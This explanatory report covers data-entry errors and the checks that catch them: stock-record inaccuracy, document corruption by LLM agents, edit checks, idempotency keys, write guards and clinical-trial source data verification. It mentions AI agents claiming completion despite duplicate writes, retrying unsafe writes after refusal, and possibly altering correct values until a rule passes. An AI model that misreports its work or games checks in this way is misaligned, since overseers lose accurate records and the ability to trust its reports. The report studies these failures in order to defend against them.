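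The police searched their tip records and found the entry labeled as spam, and Fortune reports that the site had never forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In the formula, *D* was 81 days but *u* was close to zero. That was fortunate, because a spam label does not depend on whether a tip is true. A detective who received this tip could have spent hours looking for a witness who did not exist.

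### Wrong stock records in shops

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% did not match the stock in the store. About a fifth of all the records were off by six or more units.

Even if staff enter very few transactions wrongly, 65% of records can end up wrong. Each sale, delivery and return changes a stock row, and a mistake in any of them usually remains until someone counts the shelf. Suppose each write has a 1% chance of making the row wrong. After 100 writes without a count, the chance that the row is wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Theft, breakage and misplaced goods also contribute to the real figure, because they change what is on the shelf without changing the record. An agent with a low error rate could also leave most records wrong, especially if staff stop counting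 because they trust it.

DeHoratius and Raman found that differences between product categories explained 26.4% of the variation in record inaccuracy, while differences between stores explained only 2.7%. A manager with limited time for counting would therefore gain more by focusing on the worst categories than on the worst stores. A pharmacy might similarly count drugs with confusing package sizes more often, whichever ward they are on. Some auditing practices were also associated with more accurate records.

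There is also experimental evidence that wrong records reduce sales. RGIS, a company that counts stock for retailers, describes a study of about 100 stores and a million stock items. Test stores counted their stock and corrected the records, while control stores carried on as usual. Around 60% of the items had inaccurate records, which were off by an average of 6.6 units when too high and 6.0 when too low. Correcting the records raised sales by 4% to 8%, and even retailers with fairly accurate records benefited.

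RGIS sells stock counts, so it has a financial interest in this result. People who count a shelf may also put misplaced goods back, and some of the extra sales may have come from that rather than from corrected records. Still, the comparison with control stores makes the result much better evidence than a correlation between poor records and poor sales.

Reordering programs do little to limit the damage. Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record* describes a study of about 24,000 products in 11 British grocery stores. It notes that almost no software used by large retailers checks whether the stock figure is correct. The problem is worse when customers reserve goods online for collection, because the shop then promises an item based only on the record.

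The main study dates from 2008, so most of these errors probably came from people and from events on the shop floor. An agent's error spreads through the same later steps. A reorder program that reads 135 vials in the record orders nothing, whether the count is wrong because of theft, a tired clerk or an agent that misread a delivery note.

### Copies that look like confirmation

In hospitals, wrong information often spreads through copying. A doctor writing a daily note can copy yesterday's and change only what is new. If Monday's note gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner and nobody corrects it, Friday's note may well give the same dose. A reader would then see five notes that agree, but four of them are copies, so the five provide no more evidence than the first alone.

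Copied errors are a particular problem for models that extract data from charts. The heart registry model, for instance, usually got the arrival time wrong, because documents can disagree about it. A model or person that settles such conflicts by choosing the most common value will favour the one staff copied most often. If the right dose appears once, in a pharmacist's correction, and the wrong one appears in five notes, this method selects the wrong dose. To avoid this, the reader has to know where each value came from, and copied text rarely includes that information.

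The agent's answer may then go into a registry, where researchers see a single value with no sign of the conflict. If someone later checks the registry against the doctors' notes, most of the notes will match it. Only a comparison with the original prescription or the patient's medicine box would expose the error.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Agents can also introduce new errors each time they edit a record. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a test with 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

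Every task comes with a second task that reverses it. In one environment, a model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original ledger, so a program can score the result by comparing the two, and nobody has to write out the correct answer in advance. The program compares meaning rather than exact wording. In a recipe, for example, the score stays the same if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but drops considerably if it becomes 800 g.

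Each model made 20 edits to the same document over ten of these round trips. Every edit began in a new session, where the model received the current files and an instruction but no history. So if an earlier edit had damaged the ledger, the model had only the damaged version to work from. Sometimes the damage made a later task impossible. In the round trips the researchers sampled, this had happened in about 8% of the edits in the lowest-scoring group.

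The scores below are percentages, where 100 means the document came back intact. A large drop is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

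These were the three best of the 19 models, and on average they lost about 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 was 50%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points on its first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion on all ten round trips, its final score would have been 0.968^10, or about 72%, but it scored 80.9%. Laban and colleagues found that most of the loss came from a few large failures, whereas the formula assumes that every document loses a little on every round trip.

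At least one round trip caused a large drop in 38.1% of Gemini's runs, and these drops made up 86.3% of all the content the model lost. Losses from large drops averaged 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points per affected run, before counting any later recovery. Smaller losses together averaged only 3 points per run. The score of 80.9% is thus an average of many nearly intact documents and a minority that were badly damaged.

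Large failures also became less frequent as the runs went on, probably because some documents are harder to edit than others and fail early. Gemini had a large failure in 6.5% of its first round trips. At that rate, about 49% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 38.1% did. Repetition also helped, since most environments had fewer than ten tasks and the models had to repeat some. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after repeating a single task and its reverse ten times, but 67% after rotating through different tasks. An agent that keeps getting new kinds of work may therefore do worse than the models did in the main experiment.

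This pattern makes a short trial unreliable. Someone who inspects five of Gemini's documents after the first two edits has a 71% chance of seeing no large failure. Early scores can also rank models wrongly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% respectively after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20.

Better models also leave damage that is harder to see. For the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, 70% to 73% of the loss was missing content, which a reader might notice because the document gets shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 22% to 27% was missing content, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the rows in a ledger before and after an edit would catch much of the missing content but very little of the wrong content.

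The scores depend heavily on the size and type of document. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Models did best on computer code, and 17 of the 19 edited Python files with almost no loss. Newer models also did much better than older ones. After 20 edits, GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Models released since the test are likely to lose less.

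A loss of 25% would be far too high an estimate for an agent that changes one quantity in a stock table. In the main test, the models had to write out the whole edited document, so any part of it could change by accident. Giving them tools to read and write files and run code did not help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without, partly because it often rewrote files itself when it could have used code. The pharmacy would face the same risk if its agent rewrote a whole stock spreadsheet after each delivery. A mistake in the meropenem entry could then come with damage to the entries for drugs that were not on the delivery note. If the agent's tool can change only one row at a time, a single faulty write can't damage other rows.

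## Fixed rules applied at the moment of writing

A fixed rule can stop a wrong value before it is committed. The rule is a short piece of code that runs on every proposed write and always gives the same result for the same input. It takes up a person's time only when it flags something. Clinical data managers use fixed rules called edit checks, mostly as warnings. *Edit Check Design Principles* (2023), a chapter of their professional guidelines, describes messages that prompt the person entering the data to recheck a value before saving it. A database *constraint* is stricter, because the database refuses any write that breaks it and returns an error.

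The table gives a pharmacy example of each kind of rule, and a wrong write that would still get through.

| Kind of rule | Example | A wrong write that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The quantity is a whole number | 200 vials when 120 arrived |
| Range | One delivery adds between 1 and 1,000 vials | 100 vials when 10 arrived |
| Required field | Every delivery has a batch number and an expiry date | The batch number of the next drug on the note |
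| Reference to an existing record | The product code matches a row in the drug table | Ceftriaxone 2 g when 1 g arrived |
| Uniqueness | Each line of a delivery note appears only once | The same line under a misread note number |
| Agreement between fields | Boxes times vials per box equals vials added | 20 boxes and 200 vials when 12 boxes arrived |
| Row limit | One delivery line changes exactly one row | A change to one row, but the wrong one |
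| Required earlier step | An agent reads a patient's potassium result before ordering potassium | An order that ignores the result |

A row limit works because, before the commit, the database can count the rows a command affects. If clearing out expired batches normally removes about 30 rows a month, a limit of 100 would stop a command about to delete 4,000. Requiring a command to change exactly one row also catches a command that changes nothing, which a database would otherwise report as a success.

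The program that runs the agent's tools can require a read before a write by logging every read and checking the log. For example, it can refuse a potassium order unless the log contains a recent test result for the same patient. The log proves that the agent received the result, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly.

### Why a plausible wrong value passes

Most of these rules test whether a value is possible or usual, and a wrong value can easily be both. *Edit Check Design Principles* gives the example of a rule that accepts blood pressures from 80 to 200 mmHg. If a nurse measured 128 and the agent enters 182, the rule accepts the entry. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of clinical agents. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, including every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong codes that were valid for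 something else.

A narrower range catches more errors. If the pharmacy had capped meropenem entries at 60 vials per delivery, the agent could not have entered 10 vials as 100. But the cap would also block the entry for a genuine delivery of 80 vials during an outbreak.

Comparing the value with a second piece of information often works better. Only 10 vials of the meropenem order were still outstanding, so a rule that compares each delivery with the open order would have refused 100. The same rule would have accepted the wrong ceftriaxone entry, because the pharmacy had ordered 20 boxes. Comparing the agent's entries with a total printed on the delivery note would catch that error. If the printed total is 31 boxes and the agent enters 20 boxes of ceftriaxone where 12 arrived, its entries add up to 39. Rules that use several forms or tables are harder to program than a range check, according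 to the same guidelines, and usually run after entry.

Rules can contain mistakes too. The international ICH guideline for trials says teams should choose automated checks according to risk and validate them. To test the blood pressure rule, *Edit Check Design Principles* recommends trying values below 80 and above 200, and exactly 80 and 200, which the rule should accept.

### Repeated writes after a timeout

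Suppose a table lists 40 vials of ceftriaxone, and the agent sends a command to add 120 more but gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the database may have carried it out but the reply was lost, or the request may still be on its way. Sending it again is right only if the first request never arrived and never will. Otherwise the table ends up at 280 vials when it should show 160, even though each write looks normal on its own.

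Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. Most runs included a deliberate fault, so the results show how agents respond to faults, not how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models made a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always read the record back before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they made one in 56% of runs, because they read the record, found nothing and sent the request again, and both took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, they made one in 74% of runs. The agent saw only a success message, so it had no reason to investigate.

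Waiting longer before reading back helps only if someone knows how long a request can be delayed. An agent that resends after ten minutes will create a duplicate whenever the first request takes longer than that. Li tried delays of between 40 seconds and two hours. Software that assumed a maximum delay of one hour still produced duplicates in 16% of runs, which lasted 50 simulated minutes on average. Agents made fewer duplicates when they could not read the record back (13%, compared with around 30% when they could), because they usually asked a human operator instead.

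The standard remedy for duplicate writes is to give each request an identifier, called an *idempotency key*. The service stores the key with the request's result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns that result and changes nothing. When Li made keys available for every write, agents used them in 98% of runs and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When the first request was delayed, agents resent it with the original key 432 times and created no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

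It is safer for the software around the model to choose the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the right key and, in some versions of the prompt, a second key that would give no protection. The model retried with the right key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time, but a pharmacy has no reason to rely on that when ordinary code can choose the key.

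Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute each key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a time window in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. In the pharmacy, a retry just after the window closes would get a new key, so the service would not recognise it as a repeat. The key would also change if the agent reread a poor scan and saw 72 boxes where it had first seen 12. The delivery note number and line number make a better key because they stay the same. A service can also refuse a known key that comes with different content, as the billing service in Li's test did, and this would bring the two conflicting readings to a pharmacist's attention. Services may delete old keys, and the one described in *RetryBench* keeps them for 24 hours. A uniqueness rule on delivery lines in the pharmacy's own database lasts as long as the record does.

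Many software libraries resend failed requests automatically, before the model sees any error. In Li's test, automatic resending cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, so a pharmacy should turn it off for any write without a key. The pharmacy also can't rely on the agent to mention duplicates. In 90% of the runs with duplicates in the main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

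### Changes between the read and the commit

An agent may take a minute to process a delivery note, and other people use the stock table in the meantime. Suppose the agent reads a quantity of 40 vials, a nurse takes 5, and the agent then sets the quantity to 160 to record a delivery of 120. This overwrites the nurse's withdrawal and leaves the recorded quantity 5 vials too high. A command to add 120 vials avoids the error because the database adds them to the current quantity when the change commits. This command needs a request key, though, because running it twice would count the delivery twice, whereas setting the quantity to 160 twice in a row has the same effect as setting it once.

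Other writes depend on a fact that may have stopped being true. For example, an agent may be about to release a batch for use because its quality check reads "passed". A *version guard* gives every row a number that goes up with each change, and the database accepts the write only if the number is the same as when the agent read the row. A *condition guard* includes the required fact in the command, so the database releases the batch only if the check still reads "passed". If someone changes the check to "failed" in the meantime, both guards block the release. If a colleague only corrects the batch's shelf location, the version guard blocks the release unnecessarily, while the condition guard allows it.

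Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these guards on 16 computer administration tasks, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open-weight models and replayed each under every guard. They also ran 3,520 scripted tests per guard on the PostgreSQL database, with changes timed to fall between the agent's read and its write. The change was harmless in 1,600 of these tests.

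| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all tests | Blocked after a harmless change | Safe outcomes, share of all tests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Block after any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Block after any change to the row (version guard) | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
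| Block if the needed condition fails (condition guard) | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the row, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

A test counted as a safe outcome if the record ended up in the right state, even if another program had put it there, which is why some guards score above the 54.5% recorded without a guard. The row lock did best because it made the other program wait until the agent had finished. The replayed proposals gave the same ranking, with 39.3% unsafe writes without a guard.

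Every guard took less than a thousandth of a second, which is negligible. The main drawback is that guards can block work. On a busy stock table where most changes are harmless, a version guard would repeatedly force the agent to start again.

The 45.5% depends on how Zheng and colleagues set up the tests and doesn't predict how often an unguarded agent would cause harm. They also ran a test in which up to 16 programs changed the data at random moments while the agent paused for up to 0.3 seconds. Without a guard, unsafe writes reached 66.0% in the harshest setting. Checking the data and then writing in a separate step kept them to 0.2% or less, because little time passed between the two steps. A pharmacy whose database offers no guards would therefore gain a lot just by having its software reread the row immediately before each write.

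The version guard can fail if the model has to copy the version number. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. The wrong number sometimes happened to match the changed row's version, so 14.7% of the model's replayed decisions ended in unsafe writes. There were no unsafe writes when the software stored the number itself, so ordinary code should handle version numbers, as it should request keys.

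The condition guard's perfect score applies only to the conditions written into its rules. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the rules did not cover, and the condition guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three of them because the row had changed. One of the two it missed was the deletion of a file that another program had just started to use. The database recorded that use in a different table, so the file's row had not changed.

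Adding a condition that nothing uses the file worked if the other program had finished recording its use, but failed in all 100 trials where that program was still recording it. Making both programs lock the file's row first solved the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds. The pharmacy would have the same problem if an agent deleted a batch while a nurse was recording a dose from it.

A condition guard is better for most stock entries, because the conditions are few and the rows change all day. A version guard suits rare and serious writes, such as merging two patients' records, where nobody can be sure they have listed every condition that matters and an unnecessary block does little harm.

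The wording of the refusal also affects what the agent does next. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried the same unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. The rate was 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. *Edit Check Design Principles* advises against telling people the expected range, because this could bias their answer. An agent that learns the maximum is 1,000 vials might likewise enter 1,000. A good message would therefore explain what is wrong with the write without suggesting a number that would pass.

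### Automatic queries in clinical trials

When an entry in a clinical trial fails an edit check, the data-capture software can send the hospital a question, called an automatic query. *Achieving Optimal Patient Data Quality* (2013), an article by Medidata in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that these queries prompted 48.8% of all data corrections in the company's database of more than 6,000 studies. Medidata sells this kind of software and uses the figure to argue that programming the checks is worth the effort.

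The figure isn't a detection rate, because it leaves out every error that nobody found. Automatic queries also come first, so some mistakes that a person would have spotted later are attributed to them. *Industry Metric Indicates Low ROI with Full Source Document Verification*, an earlier Medidata article in Applied Clinical Trials (2012), reports that only automatic queries could prompt corrections in the first four hours, and that just under 3% of fields changed after that. Medidata describes the other 97% as ready for analysis, but they would include a blood pressure of 182 that should have been 128 if nobody had questioned it.

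The share can also be far lower. *Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection* describes a cancer research system that drew on patients' health records. Staff raised 5,617 of its 5,752 queries about individual fields by hand, and automatic checks raised the other 2% or so. These figures count queries rather than corrections, but the gap is wide enough that much of it probably reflects which rules each team had programmed. Of the queries raised by hand, 3,973 were about missing data, and required-field rules might have raised many of those at entry. Half of the missing-data queries took more than five days to resolve.

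### Rules that raise too many alarms

The main drawback of fixed rules is the time people spend on false alarms. People who see many unnecessary warnings also tend to start dismissing warnings unread, including the ones that matter. Garza and colleagues warn that this *alert fatigue* may make on-screen checks impractical in hospital record systems, where warnings about a patient's treatment often have to take priority.

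Rules that each raise few false alarms can raise many together. Suppose the pharmacy has 30 rules and each one flags 0.5% of correct entries, independently of the others. A correct entry then has a 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%, chance of getting at least one flag. With 9,900 correct entries, that makes roughly 1,380 false alarms, which take 46 hours to review at two minutes each. If the rules also catch 30 of the 100 wrong entries, only one flagged entry in 47 is wrong, and a pharmacist who has just dismissed 40 flags in a row may well dismiss that one too.

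Moving to electronic entry can increase this workload. In *Electronic Versus Traditional Data Collection* (2019), a randomised trial with 78 patients, electronic capture produced an average of 4.92 queries per patient, compared with 1.88 for the traditional method. About 30% of the queries in the electronic group needed no intervention.

A rule that never fires does little harm. Medidata's article says that many edit checks never fire, and compares them to cheap insurance. Rules that fire often and are usually wrong waste the most work. *Edit Check Design Principles* recommends weighing the value of each less important check against the work of closing its flags, and changing or deleting checks that prove ineffective in use. The pharmacy can do this by counting, for each rule, how many flags led to a correction. A rule with 400 flags a month and two corrections takes almost seven hours of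 work per error found. That may be reasonable for a drug that patients can't go without, but it is hard to justify for disposable gloves.

A badly chosen rule does damage when it refuses a correct entry, even though agents don't tire of warnings. If the agent can't record a genuine delivery, the table shows too little stock and the reorder program buys drugs that are already on the shelf. The agent may also change a correct number until the rule accepts it. A refused entry should therefore go to a pharmacist with the delivery note, and the agent should not be allowed to keep guessing.

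## Comparing the entry with its source

The wrong ceftriaxone entry passed the fixed rules, so someone has to compare it with the delivery note. For decades, people who run clinical trials used this kind of comparison, called source data verification (SDV), as their main way to ensure data quality. Researchers have since measured what it finds and what it costs.

### How monitors verify trial data

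The company or university that runs a trial, called its sponsor, employs monitors who visit the hospitals taking part. A monitor checks an entry in the case report form, such as the blood pressure at the second visit, against the patient's medical record. If the two differ, the monitor sends the hospital a query, and the staff correct the form or explain the difference. Some monitors now do this from their own offices, with read-only access to the hospital's records.

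If an entry differs from its source, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The monitor can also make mistakes, because finding a value in a long chart is the same kind of work as abstraction. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues expect SDV to have a similarly high error rate to abstraction. They reviewed 28 articles and found none that measured what share of all errors SDV detects. They call it ironic that trials must keep calibration records for every device but not for this manual check.

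Even a perfect monitor can only show that a copy matches its source. If a nurse used a cuff that was too small and wrote down 150 for a patient whose blood pressure was really 130, the form will also show 150 and pass the check. If an agent takes an order by telephone and nobody keeps a recording, the monitor has no source to compare with the entry.

### What verification costs

Published estimates collected by Hamidi and colleagues put source data verification (SDV) at 25% to 40% of a trial's total cost and 46% of monitors' time on site. The cost estimate may be too high, because *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that all on-site monitoring made up 25% to 30% of the cost of large heart trials. If SDV took 46% of that, it would account for about 12% to 14% of the total cost, which is still a lot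 for one check.

I-SPY COVID, a trial of drugs for 1,111 severely ill patients, ran without source data verification (SDV) because monitors could not visit hospitals during the pandemic. After all the trial's arms had closed, one funder demanded SDV, and staff checked data from 333 patients. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of this work, which took 61,073 person-hours and cost $6.1 million. It changed 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%. That is about 11 minutes and $18 per field checked, and nearly 50 hours and $4,900 per field changed. Nine recovery dates changed, by a median of two days, and the trial's conclusions stayed the same.

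Each correction cost so much partly because the trial had few errors to find. Its staff filled in a short checklist of common complications for every patient every day. At 15 sites, software eventually copied laboratory results and medication data directly from hospital records. The same hours of checking would have produced more corrections in a trial with worse data.

Checking a stock entry is also much quicker than searching a chart. A pharmacist with the delivery note and the entry on one screen might need half a minute per line. If 1% of entries are wrong and the pharmacist spots them all, finding each error takes 50 minutes on average.

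### How many errors it finds

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed studies. It was a joint project of TransCelerate, a non-profit through which drug companies cooperate, and the software company Medidata. In the median study, source data verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the fields. All methods together corrected 3.7%, including 1.4% prompted by automatic queries.

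Sheetz and colleagues could not see why staff had changed a value, so they inferred it from the timing. They credited SDV with any change made while a monitor's query was open, or shortly after a monitor had verified the data if no other query could explain the change. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with SDV, and later reviews would have caught some of the errors anyway. The share credited to SDV varied by field of medicine, from 0.5% in studies of how a drug moves through the body to 2.7% in cancer studies.

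They conclude that SDV has a negligible effect on data quality. But 1.1% is 110 fields in 10,000, slightly more than all the wrong entries in the invented pharmacy, which has a 1% error rate. Removing that many errors would matter to someone who orders drugs from the table.

*Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015) measured how many errors remain after SDV. After three large trials had closed their databases, the researchers compared every field for 2,566 participants, more than 3 million fields, with the source. They found errors at every site and in 0.45% of fields overall. The rate was 0.27% where monitors had done complete SDV during the trial and 0.53% where they had done only partial SDV.

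Andersen and colleagues calculate that monitors have to verify about 370 fields completely to avoid one error, which may well be trivial. But monitors had also done some checking of the partly verified data, so avoiding one error took fewer than 370 extra checks.

The two studies covered different trials, so combining them gives only a rough guess at SDV's detection rate. If SDV corrects 110 fields in 10,000 and leaves 27 wrong, it catches 110 of 137 errors, or about 80%. The true rate is probably lower, because this figure includes some corrections that SDV did not cause and leaves out any errors that the final check missed.

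### One cancer trial, analysed twice

Correcting errors is worth a lot of money only if the errors would have affected a decision. Tudur Smith and colleagues tested this directly in a British trial of 533 patients with advanced cancer. Near the end of the trial, monitors compared the important data for every patient with the hospital records and entered the verified values in a separate database. The researchers then ran the same analyses on both databases. For survival, they also used dates of death from the national register.

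| Result | Original data | After full SDV | With the death register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | 469 | 498 | 499 |
| Hazard ratio for survival | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Hazard ratio for survival without the cancer getting worse | 1.29 | 1.30 | |
| Odds ratio for tumour response | 2.45 | 1.67 | |

The hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients in the two groups die. Here 1.18 means that the death rate was 18% higher in the control group than in the group on the new treatment. The ratio stayed the same even though the monitors changed a good deal of data. The date of diagnosis differed for 9.9% of patients, and the original database lacked 29 deaths, 15 in the control group and 14 in the treatment group. Two recorded dates of death, one in each group, were a year too early. The errors affected both groups about equally, so the comparison between them hardly changed.

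Tumour response, which doctors judge by measuring on CT scans whether tumours have shrunk, turned out differently. In the original data, 26 of 266 control patients and 56 of 267 treated patients responded. The odds ratio divides the odds of a response in the treatment group by the odds in the control group, so it was (56/211) ÷ (26/240), or 2.45. After SDV, there were 33 responders in the control group and 51 in the treatment group, which gives (51/216) ÷ (33/233), or 1.67. Seven more responders in the control group and five fewer in the treatment group cut the ratio by about a third. Both ratios favour the new treatment, but the second suggests a considerably smaller benefit.

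Most of the change came from the two databases containing different scans. The monitors found 125 scans that the original database lacked, and missed 35 that it had. Of the 460 scans classified in both, 62 were classified differently. Nobody knows which odds ratio is closer to the truth. Some of the extra scans were probably outside the trial's schedule, and the monitors may not have had the medical knowledge to interpret them. The monitors also missed four ineligible patients whom the original team had identified.

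Tudur Smith and colleagues estimate that SDV of the survival data alone would have cost £21,412, compared with £2,023 for using the death register. Neither figure includes the hospitals' own time. The register also doesn't depend on the hospital's file, so it can expose a mistake in that file. For the scans, the researchers recommend keeping a list of those that should arrive and having experts review them without knowing who got which treatment.

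A pharmacy can check its entries without rereading every note. It can compare them with the wholesaler's monthly statement, which comes from outside the pharmacy, or with a list of outstanding orders, which shows the deliveries that should have led to an entry.

### Checking only part of the data

The best test of risk-based monitoring is ADAMON, an experiment in 11 academic trials reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017). It randomly assigned 213 trial sites to one of two schemes. In the full scheme, monitors verified all the data for every patient. In the lighter scheme, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only a share of patients, at least 20% or 50% depending on the site. In low-risk trials, they visited each site once. Monitors spent 2.7 times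 as long on site under the full scheme as under the lighter one.

Independent auditors who didn't know which scheme a site had used then checked the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation of the trial's rules for 64.2% of patients under the full scheme and 59.2% under the lighter one. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, neither scheme appeared better. The data are compatible with full monitoring being better by at most 8.2 percentage points. ADAMON left out high-risk trials, where the lighter scheme would have been nearly as extensive as the full one.

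The ADAMON auditors' findings included undated consent forms, ignored rules about changing a dose and late reports of serious events. The auditors did not count wrong values. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the findings on needlessly complicated trial rules, a problem that comparing two documents cannot fix. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many wrong values remain in a database when monitors check fewer entries.

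*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023) counted wrong values by comparing trial data with its sources after the trials had ended. It checked about 1.7 million fields from trials with classic monitoring and about 320,000 from trials with risk-based monitoring.

| Data | Errors left by classic monitoring | Errors left by risk-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 0.37% | 0.40% |
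| Fields most important for judging whether the drug works | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Fields most important for safety | 0.67% | 0.49% |

Risk-based monitoring left 3 more errors per 10,000 fields overall, but 13 fewer per 10,000 in the data that decided whether the drug worked. The difference in the safety data could be due to chance. A plausible explanation for the fewer errors in the data on whether the drug worked is that monitors check a short list of important fields more carefully than a long list of every field. But the researchers compared different trials, four of them at the same three Danish sites, according to *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, which accompanies the review by Hamidi and colleagues. They did not assign the methods at random, so the differences may partly reflect the trials themselves or the staff's growing experience.

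Choosing which sites to check is hard. Many sponsors send monitors to sites that set off *triggers*, which are warning signs such as late forms or many unanswered queries. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) describes the TEMPER study, which matched 42 triggered sites with 42 similar sites that had set off few or no triggers. Monitors visited all of them and found a new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the triggered sites and 81.0% of the others.

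Many of these problems concerned paperwork for renewing patients' consent. When these were excluded, 85.7% of the sites with more warning signs and 59.5% of the sites with few had a serious problem, so the triggers were somewhat informative but still missed many sites with problems. Slow answers to queries, departures from the protocol and general concern among the trial staff were modestly useful triggers, while the number of patients a site had recruited was not useful. A pharmacy that checks only suspicious-looking entries would probably miss many errors too, so it should also check some entries chosen at random.

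Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, is moderately certain that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive monitoring at preventing major and critical problems. It has little certainty about the other outcomes it examined. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that the approaches look so similar because source data verification (SDV) itself misses many errors, in which case doing less of it will not make the data much worse.

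### Missing events, fraud and training

SDV has one clear advantage over fixed rules: a monitor who reads the whole record may find something that never reached the form. A rule can flag an empty box for a blood test that every patient should have, but it can't flag a heart attack that was left off the form, because most patients don't have one.

Sheetz and colleagues found signs of this in the timing of *adverse events*, the medical problems that patients have during a trial. In the median study, sites recorded 7.5% of these events within a day of a monitor verifying the visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. The monitors did not necessarily discover all of these events, because some sites may have been waiting for laboratory results. In TEMPER, 37 major findings were serious events or outcomes that a site had failed to report, and 20 major or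 critical findings were values that did not match the source.

Lighter monitoring also did worst here in ADAMON. Among the serious events that sites had not reported on time, 18% were still unreported at the audit under the full scheme and 31% under the lighter one, or about 3 and 6 unreported events per 100 audited patients. These rates are not adjusted for differences between the trials, but monitors can't find an event in a patient's record if they never open it.

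Critics of SDV reply that there are cheaper ways to find missing events. Sponsors can look for sites that report unusually few events and send monitors only there. They can also ask about common events directly, as I-SPY COVID did with its daily checklist. SDV of 333 very ill patients in that trial added only two adverse events. Hamidi and colleagues also note that missing events had no significant effect on trial results in the studies that tested for one.

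Fraud is another traditional reason for sending monitors. The US National Institutes of Health tightened its monitoring requirements after the discovery of fraud in a large group of breast cancer trials. Confirming that each patient exists is sensible, but a dishonest doctor can invent a medical record that matches the form. Tudur Smith and colleagues describe a large stroke trial in which one site fabricated data on 438 patients. Visiting monitors missed the fabrication, and statisticians discovered it by examining the accumulated data centrally.

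An agent that invents a value is easier to catch, because it usually doesn't invent a source as well. If an entry has no delivery note, somebody should ask where the entry came from. This protection disappears when an agent writes both the source and the entry. If an agent summarises a telephone call and then fills in an order from its summary, comparing the two will not reveal anything the agent misheard.

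ADAMON found no sign that monitoring trains the people who enter the data, a plausible benefit that supporters also claim. Later patients at a site had about as many problems as earlier ones. But monitors got many existing problems repaired. Of the consent problems they had reported, 69% no longer appeared in the audit.

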